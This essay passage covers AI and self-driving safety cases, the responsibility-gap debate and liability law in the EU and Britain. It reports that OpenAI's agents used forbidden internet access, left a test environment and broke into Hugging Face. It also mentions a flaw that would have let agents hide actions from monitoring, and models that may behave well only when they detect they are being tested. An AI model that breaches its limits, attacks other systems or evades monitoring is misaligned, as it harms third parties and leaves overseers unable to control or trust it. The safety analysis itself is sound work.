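| It detects vehicles ahead | Recorded drives with every vehicle labelled | The recordings include the streets and weather it will meet | A kind of vehicle that is missing from the recordings |
| It keeps a safe distance from them | Proof of the following rule | Its brakes and tyres match the numbers in the proof | Worn tyres or ice |
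| It stops safely if a part fails | Tests with parts switched off | The backup doesn't depend on the failed part | One fault that disables both |
| It crashes less often than people do | Miles driven on the same streets | Later updates made nothing worse | An update with a new fault |

A safety case differs most from a set of test results in the third column. A reader can accept that the recorded drives went well and still deny that they represent the city in winter. Writing out the argument also shows how doubts accumulate. If the main claim depends on all four smaller claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 19% chance that at least one is wrong.

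UL 4600 is one of two standards that apply this approach to vehicles. The standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. It requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a safety case covering many listed topics, but sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. Once the vehicle is in use, the developer should also keep measuring whether the claims in the case still hold. For example, a developer who had claimed that its cars avoid fixed objects when pulling over would have to revise the case after one of them hit a utility pole.

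ISO 21448 covers harm that happens when nothing has broken. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complained in 2017 that the car industry had a standard for faulty hardware and software bugs, ISO 26262, but none for a working car that makes a dangerous decision. ISO 21448, published in 2022, partly fills that gap. Engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system to handle the known hazards, search for unknown ones, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument can become part of a UL 4600 safety case. Under this scheme, people crossing the road outside a crosswalk in Tempe were a known hazard that Uber's software was not designed to handle.

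### From "it cannot" to "it would not"

Clymer and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) that the main argument in an AI system's safety case has to change as the system becomes more capable. A car's safety case, by contrast, can keep roughly the same structure as the car improves.

The simplest argument is that the system can't do serious harm. Developers support it by giving a model dangerous tasks under controlled conditions and showing that it fails at them. The UK AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025 that models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of capability were enough. This argument doesn't depend on the model's goals. It no longer holds once the model can do the dangerous tasks, and it can fail earlier if someone gives the model better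 tools than the testers did.

The developer must then argue that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model attempted it. The evidence comes from having people or other models try to get past the safeguards. One undiscovered gap can invalidate this argument, as happened when OpenAI's agents left a test environment that OpenAI had checked.

If a model could get around any practical safeguard, the developer has to argue that it would not do harm even though it could. This is much harder to support, since a model may behave well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* introduces a 2024 sketch of how to argue that a model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own, but describes the sketch as lacking crucial details a strong case would need.

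Finally, if people can no longer judge the evidence themselves, they might rely on AI advisers to tell them whether a system is safe. But they would first need good reason to trust the advisers, which raises the previous problem again. Experiments by Engels and colleagues on chains of AI overseers are not encouraging.

### Where current models stand

A model can be at different points in this sequence for different kinds of harm. OpenAI can no longer use the "it cannot" argument for attacks on computer systems, because its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, already required safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development if the capability was "Critical".

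OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" to prevent harm while it is developing a model. Instead, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Once people outside the research environment use a model, the safety argument depends more on the model's own conduct, alongside other controls. OpenAI therefore mainly uses the second argument, with some reliance on the third.

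The third argument is not yet sufficient on its own. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but also its riskiest, so better behavior did not remove the need for safeguards.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover how training rewards behaviour and how developers contain and monitor the model, but not how the model is used after training.

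*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule would probably not have stopped the test behind the Hugging Face attack, because staff responded to the alert in June and advised that the test could continue.

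### Who checks the argument?

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the objection that safety cases may reward motivated reasoning over an objective assessment of risk. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find a way to do it. Suppose a car no safer than human drivers takes 20 independent tests and has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck. It has a 64% chance of passing at least one. A developer who reports only that one can write a persuasive safety case in which every sentence is true.

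The developer also gains from a favourable answer. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's own managers would also hold the vetoes it proposed in September. By contrast, Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with regulations.

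Clymer expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because writing them helps researchers think more clearly. That is a good reason to write one, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe the conclusion. A safety case does give outsiders an explicit chain of claims to challenge, but to challenge it well they need to know what the author left out.

One proposed remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the company, with enough access to see failed tests as well as successful ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A safety case that relied on that monitoring would have been wrong. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected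 its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An embedded evaluator could check them, but may hesitate to publish bad news if continued access depends on the company.

Audits required by law, as under Illinois's 2026 legislation, give a company less choice about whether it is examined. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company followed its own procedures, but judging whether those procedures are good enough requires a standard set outside the company. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could supply such a standard, but its founders would also be the companies under examination.

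OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, after blocking internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out. According to The Straits Times, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. In November the company described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to release.

By December, OpenAI was proposing shared standards requiring every company to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the test would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its capabilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, showing that a system can be trusted would not be enough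 to justify using it.

The proposal would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI has not specified who would enforce the limits.

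## Whether capable machines leave no one responsible

A company can test a machine carefully and write an honest safety case, and the machine may still hurt someone in a way that nobody expected. The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for such a harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control to choose a different outcome.
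2. The makers and operators of learning machines can't predict or control them well enough.
3. The machine isn't responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias is concerned with the people and doesn't discuss whether the machine could be responsible, but his conclusion needs the claim that it can't.

With ordinary machines, he says, the operating manual divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. Operators can learn from it what the machine will do, so they accept responsibility for the results when they switch it on. If the machine does anything else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine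 that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses and records how difficult each stretch was. It relies on these records and drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say the method was sensible and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on facts it had collected on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so its maker has to permit them. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, and concludes that morality and law will have to change.

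His argument depends more on a machine's unpredictability than on its capability. In another of his examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a child. A more capable machine widens the gap only if its behaviour is also harder to predict, which is more likely in open-ended work than in driving.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow finds nobody to charge instead, whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine.

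Sparrow thinks this makes such weapons unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. John Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's conclusion that using these weapons would be unfair either to the casualties or to an officer who took the blame for something beyond their control.

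Sparrow claims that the more autonomous a machine is, the less its designers and commanders should be held responsible for what it does. He defines a fully autonomous agent as one that acts on ends it has in some sense chosen for itself, and he holds that nobody else can be responsible for such an agent's actions. An AI agent that works for days without approval is highly autonomous in the engineering sense, but may not be autonomous at all in Sparrow's. His definition makes the claim nearly true by definition, but it is hard to know whether any real weapon meets it. Sparrow expects even very advanced AI to fall in a "grey area" between determined systems and full moral agents.

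Requiring a person to approve every strike would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubts the requirement would last, because the pace of battle keeps increasing and a human operator may become a disadvantage.

### Answering for a risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook from Cambridge University Press, argues that people can be responsible for things they cannot control. Suppose someone with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but is still responsible for having knowingly taken the risk. An officer who arms a child soldier is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who uses an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. Neither can predict a particular accident, but both know what kinds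 can happen.

Matthias partly anticipated this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer could be to blame for selling a learning lift without warning of its dangers, but considers this a separate issue. He also denies that statistical knowledge is enough, since knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that this one will. This standard seems too strict, because the driver with epilepsy also knows only a probability.

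However, the comparison is too harsh on the owner of a self-driving car. The driver with epilepsy made the road more dangerous, whereas someone who takes a Waymo instead of driving probably makes it safer, judging by Waymo's crash record. If that Waymo hits a cyclist, the passenger took a risk, but a smaller one than most drivers take every day. Waymo could offer the same defence. The reply identifies people who must justify a risk, but sometimes they will be able to justify it.

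It also leaves out harm that nobody could have foreseen, as the chapter concedes. How much that excludes depends on how precisely we describe the harm. Hardly anyone at OpenAI could have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a rule that the scorer didn't enforce. But in May a team there had noticed agents using forbidden internet access, so it was foreseeable that agents would reach systems outside the test. On that broader description, OpenAI knew enough to be responsible for the attack. If the description is too broad ("the machine might do some harm"), all harm becomes foreseeable and the condition excuses nobody.

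### Keeping responsibility for a delegated task

Zoe Porter has argued both sides of this debate. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (2018), she, Habli and colleagues argued that any delegation leaves some gap in responsibility, because even a human delegate may ignore the delegator's wishes, and that delegating to an autonomous system widens the gap substantially. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), Porter argued that delegation explains why people remain responsible.

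In one example, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car. Sunlight through a row of trees casts stripes across the road, and the car's sensors are slow to detect a child who has run into the road. The car signals Jacinta to take over but gives her too little time, and it hits the child. She had no control, but giving up control is part of delegating. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting gives up control over how the assistant does it, and is still responsible for the result.

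Starting something doesn't make a person responsible for everything that follows. Someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter says delegation is different because the delegate acts in the delegator's place with authorisation. Jacinta set the car going in her place, its developers limited what it could do, and regulators approved it. The injury is therefore attributable to all of them, as if they had acted personally.

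Porter's account identifies who must answer for a harm, but it can still leave no one to blame. People to whom a harm is attributable must be open to moral judgement, but that judgement may be favourable. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or had a purpose that didn't justify exposing others to it. If none of this applies to Jacinta, the developers or the regulators, they still owe the child's family an explanation, but the family has nobody it can fairly blame.

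Authorisation is also harder to find when a machine does what its users prohibited. OpenAI had told its agents to work without internet access, and it did not authorise an attack on another company. When a human assistant breaks the rules, we usually shift some of the blame to the assistant. If a machine can't take any blame, then on Porter's account either all of it falls on people who forbade the act, or some of it belongs to nobody. Blame is easier to assign in OpenAI's case because the company failed to act on its warnings.

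### Commanders and employers

Armies and companies already answer for people whose actions they can't fully control. Danaher describes two legal doctrines that the scholar Neha Jain has applied to autonomous weapons. Under one of them, "innocent agency", a person is guilty of a crime committed through someone who doesn't understand it. Danaher imagines a woman who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The doctrine would cover a commander who intended a weapon to commit a war crime, or knew that it would, but not one who didn't expect it to.

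Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Negligence can be enough to make a military commander guilty, while the standard for civilian commanders is higher. The doctrine works well for a weapon with a record of attacking people who surrender, but badly for unprecedented behaviour, because a court would have to decide what a reasonable commander should have expected from a machine that had never done anything similar. If knowing that weapons are dangerous were enough, every commander who used one would be at risk of conviction. Danaher notes that this could discourage armies from using autonomous weapons at all, which opponents of such weapons would welcome.

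Schulzke replies directly to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command solves the problem because it can assign each person a share of responsibility for how they design, approve or use a weapon. That helps when several people each made a small mistake. But if everyone acted reasonably, there may be no fault to share.

A senior officer could also agree in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does. The relatives would then know whom to hold responsible, and Sparrow's complaint about unfairness would be somewhat weaker because the officer had volunteered. But the promise would not make the officer guilty of what the weapon did in the way that a pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would be guilty of the bombing.

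The law can make employers pay for an employee's negligence even if they did nothing wrong themselves. But this liability depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, which a machine cannot do.

### What happened with lifts

AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* points out that lifts had human operators about a hundred years ago. When automatic lifts replaced them, nobody complained of a responsibility gap. Responsibility for accidents moved to the manufacturer if the design was faulty, the building's owner if the maintenance was poor, or the passenger if they misused the lift.

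This shows that removing the operator doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. It doesn't answer Matthias's argument, though, because those lifts behaved the same way every day and could have had a complete manual. One of his examples is a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in a building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting.

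As the two kinds of lift suggest, a manufacturer can narrow the gap by letting a lift learn where to wait for passengers while keeping its brakes and door locks fixed. Unexpected behaviour then mostly causes delays, and the manufacturer is still responsible for falls. This is much harder with an AI agent, because its dangerous abilities are often the ones that make it useful.

### The desire to blame someone

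Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) gives a different argument for a responsibility gap, based on the distinction between compensation and punishment. If a machine injures someone, an insurance fund or a company that did nothing wrong can compensate them, but only a person who deserves punishment can justly receive it.

Danaher cites evidence that people readily interpret movement as the work of an agent, punish those who break social rules even at a cost to themselves, and match the punishment to how blameworthy they think the person was. He argues that people will therefore look for someone to punish as robots cause more harm. Robots lack the capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because in his view that takes intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and ordinary carelessness is not enough.

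After the Tempe crash, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. A more serious danger is that people who want a culprit will blame whoever was nearest, as in a moral crumple zone. Danaher argues that people will want retribution that retributive theories don't allow. He isn't arguing against robots, and unlike Matthias and Sparrow, he doesn't claim that society urgently needs to fill the gap.

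*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the reliability of the intuitions behind the desire for retribution, and so questions whether that desire deserves so much respect. If those intuitions are a poor guide to right and wrong, failing to satisfy them may not be unjust. But people would still have them, so this argument answers the moral worry better than the social one.

The Cambridge chapter doubts that a responsibility gap would matter much even if it existed. Punishment helps prevent future harm, but a programmer may be able to prevent a repeat by correcting the software. Punishment also affirms the victim's worth, but a funeral can do that too. Both points are true but incomplete. The prospect of blame may make a developer more careful before anyone is harmed, which correcting the software afterwards can't do. A funeral also can't give the relatives the explanation that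 Sparrow says they are owed.

### How an incomplete specification leads to both gaps

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces moral and legal gaps to an engineering problem, the "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what is written in its specification. This gap arises because the system is complex, its surroundings are unpredictable, and people have handed it decisions that used to depend on human judgement.

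If an obstacle blocked a lane beside a solid line, most drivers would cross the line when the way was clear, although this is illegal. An autonomous car that always obeys the line may stop instead, and the driver behind may run into it. If the designers never decided what the car should do, a tester has no standard for judging its behaviour. After a crash, the designers can also use this omission as an excuse, saying that they lacked control because the behaviour didn't reflect any intention of theirs, and that they lacked knowledge because they didn't foresee it.

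The legal version of the problem is that the victim may go uncompensated. Burton and colleagues examine it under English law as it stood in 2019, using the example of AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis. The system uses 48 measurements to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It doesn't take the patient's history into account and uses only what is in the electronic record. It might therefore recommend more fluid when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already has too much.

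If a doctor carelessly made that decision alone, the patient could sue the doctor or the hospital. If the doctor reasonably relied on the system, the doctor wasn't negligent, and the hospital can't be liable for a legal wrong by a machine. The patient could try to sue the manufacturer for negligence, but would have to prove that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger. This is difficult for the same reasons that the specification was incomplete.

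A company can save money by choosing a more dangerous machine if victims can't prove all their claims. Suppose a delivery company's drivers injure people, causing $1 million of harm a year, and the company pays for all of it. It replaces them with robots that cause $1.5 million of harm a year, but the victims can prove only $300,000 of their claims. The company saves $700,000 a year in compensation, while the public suffers 50% more harm and receives no compensation for $1.2 million of it.

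To narrow the moral gap, Burton and colleagues suggest that engineers, lawyers and people who know the setting work through borderline situations during design. They would compare their judgement of each case with their general principles, and revise one or the other until the two agree. Once designers have decided that a car may cross the line, they can test whether it does so safely, and they have to answer for the decision. The process doesn't cover what a system learns later. Developers who avoid thinking about awkward cases are still responsible for the foreseeable dangers they miss as a result.

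### Holding the machine responsible

The responsibility gap would also close if the machine could be blamed. According to AI Futures, a moral agent must understand moral reasons. Someone who understands that vaccination protects people who can't be vaccinated can work out when the advice to get vaccinated doesn't apply, without a list of exceptions. A moral agent must also be able to reflect on its own attitudes and change them, and a robot vacuum cleaner meets neither requirement.

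Language models make this test harder to apply. The OpenAI agent that called the attack on Hugging Face malicious may have understood why the attack was wrong, or it may have learned to produce text that fits such situations, and no one can tell which from its words alone.

The Cambridge chapter adds that there is no point in blaming something that blame can't affect. It considers some capacity to feel, physically or mentally, necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, since dogs can suffer and we don't blame them morally for breaking a vase. It leaves open whether machines could one day have this capacity, since it isn't obvious that you would stop feeling pain if a surgeon gradually replaced your neurons with chips that did exactly the same work. Porter also thinks future systems could come to act with genuine concern for others, and might then bear a small share of responsibility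 alongside the people who delegated to them.

Legal responsibility doesn't require feelings, since companies can be held liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for paying for the damage they cause. The aim was to compensate victims rather than assign moral blame. The Commission left the idea out of the liability rules it proposed in 2022.

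Critics objected that electronic personhood would protect companies from liability. Suppose a delivery robot is a legal person with $50,000 in its account, and it causes a $2 million injury. If only the robot is liable, the victim receives $50,000 and the company that profited from its work loses only the robot. Compulsory insurance could pay the rest, but the company would presumably pay the premiums, and the law could require insurance without making the robot a person. The objection is much weaker if the victim can also sue the company.

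Organisations can shift blame onto machines even if the machines have no new legal status. AI Futures describes how a Michigan system called MiDAS falsely accused up to 40,000 people of benefit fraud, and politicians and officials avoided responsibility by blaming the system.

Burton and colleagues reject full legal personhood for autonomous systems, partly because it would let machines own property and sue people. They would instead treat a system as if it were a person only to make its user liable. If a delivery robot did something that would be negligent in a human driver, the company using it would have to pay, as it would for an employee.

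## The view that makers should pay without proof of fault

People who favour strict liability argue that control passes from users to makers as machines become more capable, and that the duty to pay for accidents should pass with it. It makes sense for drivers to pay for the crashes they cause, because careful driving can prevent many crashes. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such control, while the company behind the taxi wrote its software, decided where it may go and can change how it drives with an overnight update. If makers had to pay without proof of fault, victims would receive compensation even when there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody deserves blame.

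Under strict liability, victims also do not have to find a careless act, such as leaving a bolt loose. A learned system's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training, so there may be no single mistake to find. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has warned that "AI is opaque even to experts or AI developers" (quoted by the law firm Freshfields, 2025).

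Makers are also better able to bear the cost. If a fleet of 100,000 cars causes $50 million of harm a year, its maker can cover that by charging $500 more per car each year, while the cost of one accident might ruin a victim. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) reports that the Law Commission gives makers' ability to spread losses and victims' difficulty in getting evidence as the original reasons for strict product liability. The maker can also use what it learns from one accident to correct every car.

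Economists add that under a negligence rule, companies don't pay for harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose a delivery robot earns its owner $1,500 a year and causes $2,000 of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If the owner pays only when it is careless, it profits from every robot it adds. If it pays for all the harm, it loses $500 a year on each robot and has a reason to stop adding them. Strict liability therefore gives companies a reason to limit both the number of tasks and the failure rate in the expected-harm formula.

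The argument from control is weaker for AI agents because users choose the tasks and often the permissions, and a deployer may connect an agent to systems its developer has never seen. If a shop gives an agent unlimited access to its bank account, the shop could probably have prevented some of the resulting losses more cheaply than the developer.

### The European Union's new rules

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853, 2024) calls liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing" the fair sharing of technological risk. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. Many law firms give the date as December 9 because the original text said "after 9 December" and the EU corrected it only in May 2026. Older products stay under the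 1985 rules unless an update changes them substantially.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that builds a system for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which matters for driverless taxis because their makers may never sell them.

Victims must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. That seems to cover Matthias's robot dog, which learned to gallop on its own and injured a child.

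Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under the new rules, a product remains within the maker's control as long as the maker can send it updates. The maker is liable if an update makes a safe car dangerous, and can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the car safe. But a car isn't defective merely because a newer version is better, so makers can improve their software without admitting that earlier versions were unsafe.

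### How a victim proves a defect

If a driverless car hits a cyclist for no apparent reason, and the cyclist presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if the car obviously malfunctioned.

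The records may be too technical to settle the matter. If proof is still excessively difficult, the cyclist has to show only that a defect is likely, and the court then presumes there was one. The same applies to proving that the defect caused the injury. A claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that explaining it is difficult. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

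These rules help victims find out what happened, but they don't specify how safe a driverless car has to be. Even a car with a much better record than human drivers will eventually hit someone. The cyclist might argue that the public expects a car to notice a bicycle in daylight, while the maker might argue that the public can't expect perfection. The directive doesn't set a failure rate or a comparison with human drivers that would settle the dispute.

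Makers also don't have to pay if they prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. What the maker itself knew is irrelevant. This defence could be important for AI because a developer could argue that nobody could have discovered in advance how its agent would behave. A victim could reply that the defect was the agent's capacity for unexpected harmful behaviour, which was already known. If the developer wins, unforeseeable harm, the hardest case for moral responsibility, also goes uncompensated. Countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

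### Which losses count

The directive covers only some victims of a defective product, and only some of their losses. This table assumes that the system was defective and that the defect caused the loss.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A driverless car injures a cyclist | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, for losses such as the cost of recovering them |
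| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data are for professional use |
| An agent loses someone's savings on a bad investment | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An agent leaks someone's medical records | No, though data protection law may help |
| Agents break into a company's servers | No, because only human beings can claim |

Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that the directive largely excludes online software sold only to businesses. Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive against OpenAI even if it had been in force in July. The directive is therefore much better suited to driverless cars, where the main risk is bodily harm, than to today's AI agents, which mostly put money, data and companies at risk. Victims can still bring claims under other national laws, but they may have to prove fault.

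Claimants have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### National laws and the split in Parliament

Directives work mainly through national laws, and most countries were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported about two months before the deadline that only Hungary and Croatia had finished passing theirs. Another 12 had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. On December 4, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) said Ireland still had not published a draft. Without a national law, a victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company,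 although courts must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can.

National laws may also differ, although the directive is supposed to stop countries from being stricter or more lenient. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found diverging interpretations in the drafts published by June. According to Eversheds Sutherland, for example, Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be, which makes it easier for victims to benefit from a presumption.

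In 2022 the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, including some that product liability doesn't cover. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, says the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid concern about over-regulation.

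The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal on October 22, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

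Van Sparrentak's comparison is a weaker argument for a new law than it seems, because the product liability directive already covers injuries from defective AI much as it covers injuries from a defective charger. The law she calls for would add more by also covering testing and development, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. The AI Act sets rules for how companies reduce risks, but as Micallef Grimaud notes, liability still depends mostly on national law. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

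### The Law Commission's compromise

The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the European rules of 1985. In December 2025, the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether the Act's definition of a product should include software. On October 8, 2026, the Commission provisionally answered yes. Its *Product liability* page lists proposals to cover AI systems however a company supplies them, compensate people for destroyed data, and cover design features of social media. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) gives infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms as examples, and notes that the EU directive doesn't expressly mention such features.

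Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes a proposal for cases in which evidence is exceptionally hard to get. The defendant would have to either accept that the product was defective and pay damages that start at 50% and can go up or down, or try to rebut a presumption of defect.

Suppose a victim has lost £100,000 and the maker can either pay about £50,000 or try to rebut the presumption, with nothing else in dispute. A maker with a 70% chance of rebutting it would expect to pay £30,000 plus legal costs if it fought, so it would probably fight. A maker with a 30% chance would expect to pay £70,000 plus costs, so it would do better to pay the £50,000. The choice gives makers a reason to act on what they know about their own products, but some victims of defective products would receive only about half of what they lost.

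None of this is law yet. The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then decide whether to act on it.

### Who answers for a car that drives itself

Britain has already passed a clearer rule for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, moves responsibility from a person to a company once the person no longer has to watch the road. The government must first authorise the car as self-driving, which requires that it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately.

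Each authorised car has an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for ensuring the car continues to meet that test. If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to correct the problem or withdraw the car's authorisation. The entity must have enough money to meet its obligations. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false safety information, can be a crime.

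The person in the driving seat becomes the *user in charge* when the self-driving feature is on. They are immune from prosecution for how the car drives, so they don't commit an offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They are still responsible for duties such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts. The car can prompt them to take over, but it must give them time to do so, and their immunity ends when that time runs out. If a vehicle has no user in charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator oversees its journeys.

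The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, if the crash had happened in Britain. Uber had hired her to watch the road and intervene, so the car would not have counted as driving itself. The Act prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming its owner for not paying attention, but test drivers face the same risk as before.

Under a separate Act from 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, but the victim doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle that dispute. The insurer may pay less if the victim was partly at fault. It can also refuse to cover an owner's own injuries if the owner tampered with the software or failed to install an update they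 knew was critical to safety.

The 2024 Act also sets a better standard for how safe a car must be. It requires the government to set safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is more demanding than Waymo's human benchmark, but also harder to test, because nobody knows how often such drivers crash.

Most of the Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, owners of private cars will not have the immunity before then. A similar rule for AI agents would be harder to write, because there is usually no moment when the user stops being in charge. A user may approve one action, ignore the next ten and then change the agent's instructions.

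### When the maker cannot pay

All these rules depend on somebody being able to pay the damages. A company with $100 billion in assets loses everything if it causes $100 billion of harm, and loses no more if it causes $1 trillion. Its shareholders usually lose only what they invested. The threat of liability therefore gives the company too little reason to prevent the larger disaster, and most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but does not require them to.

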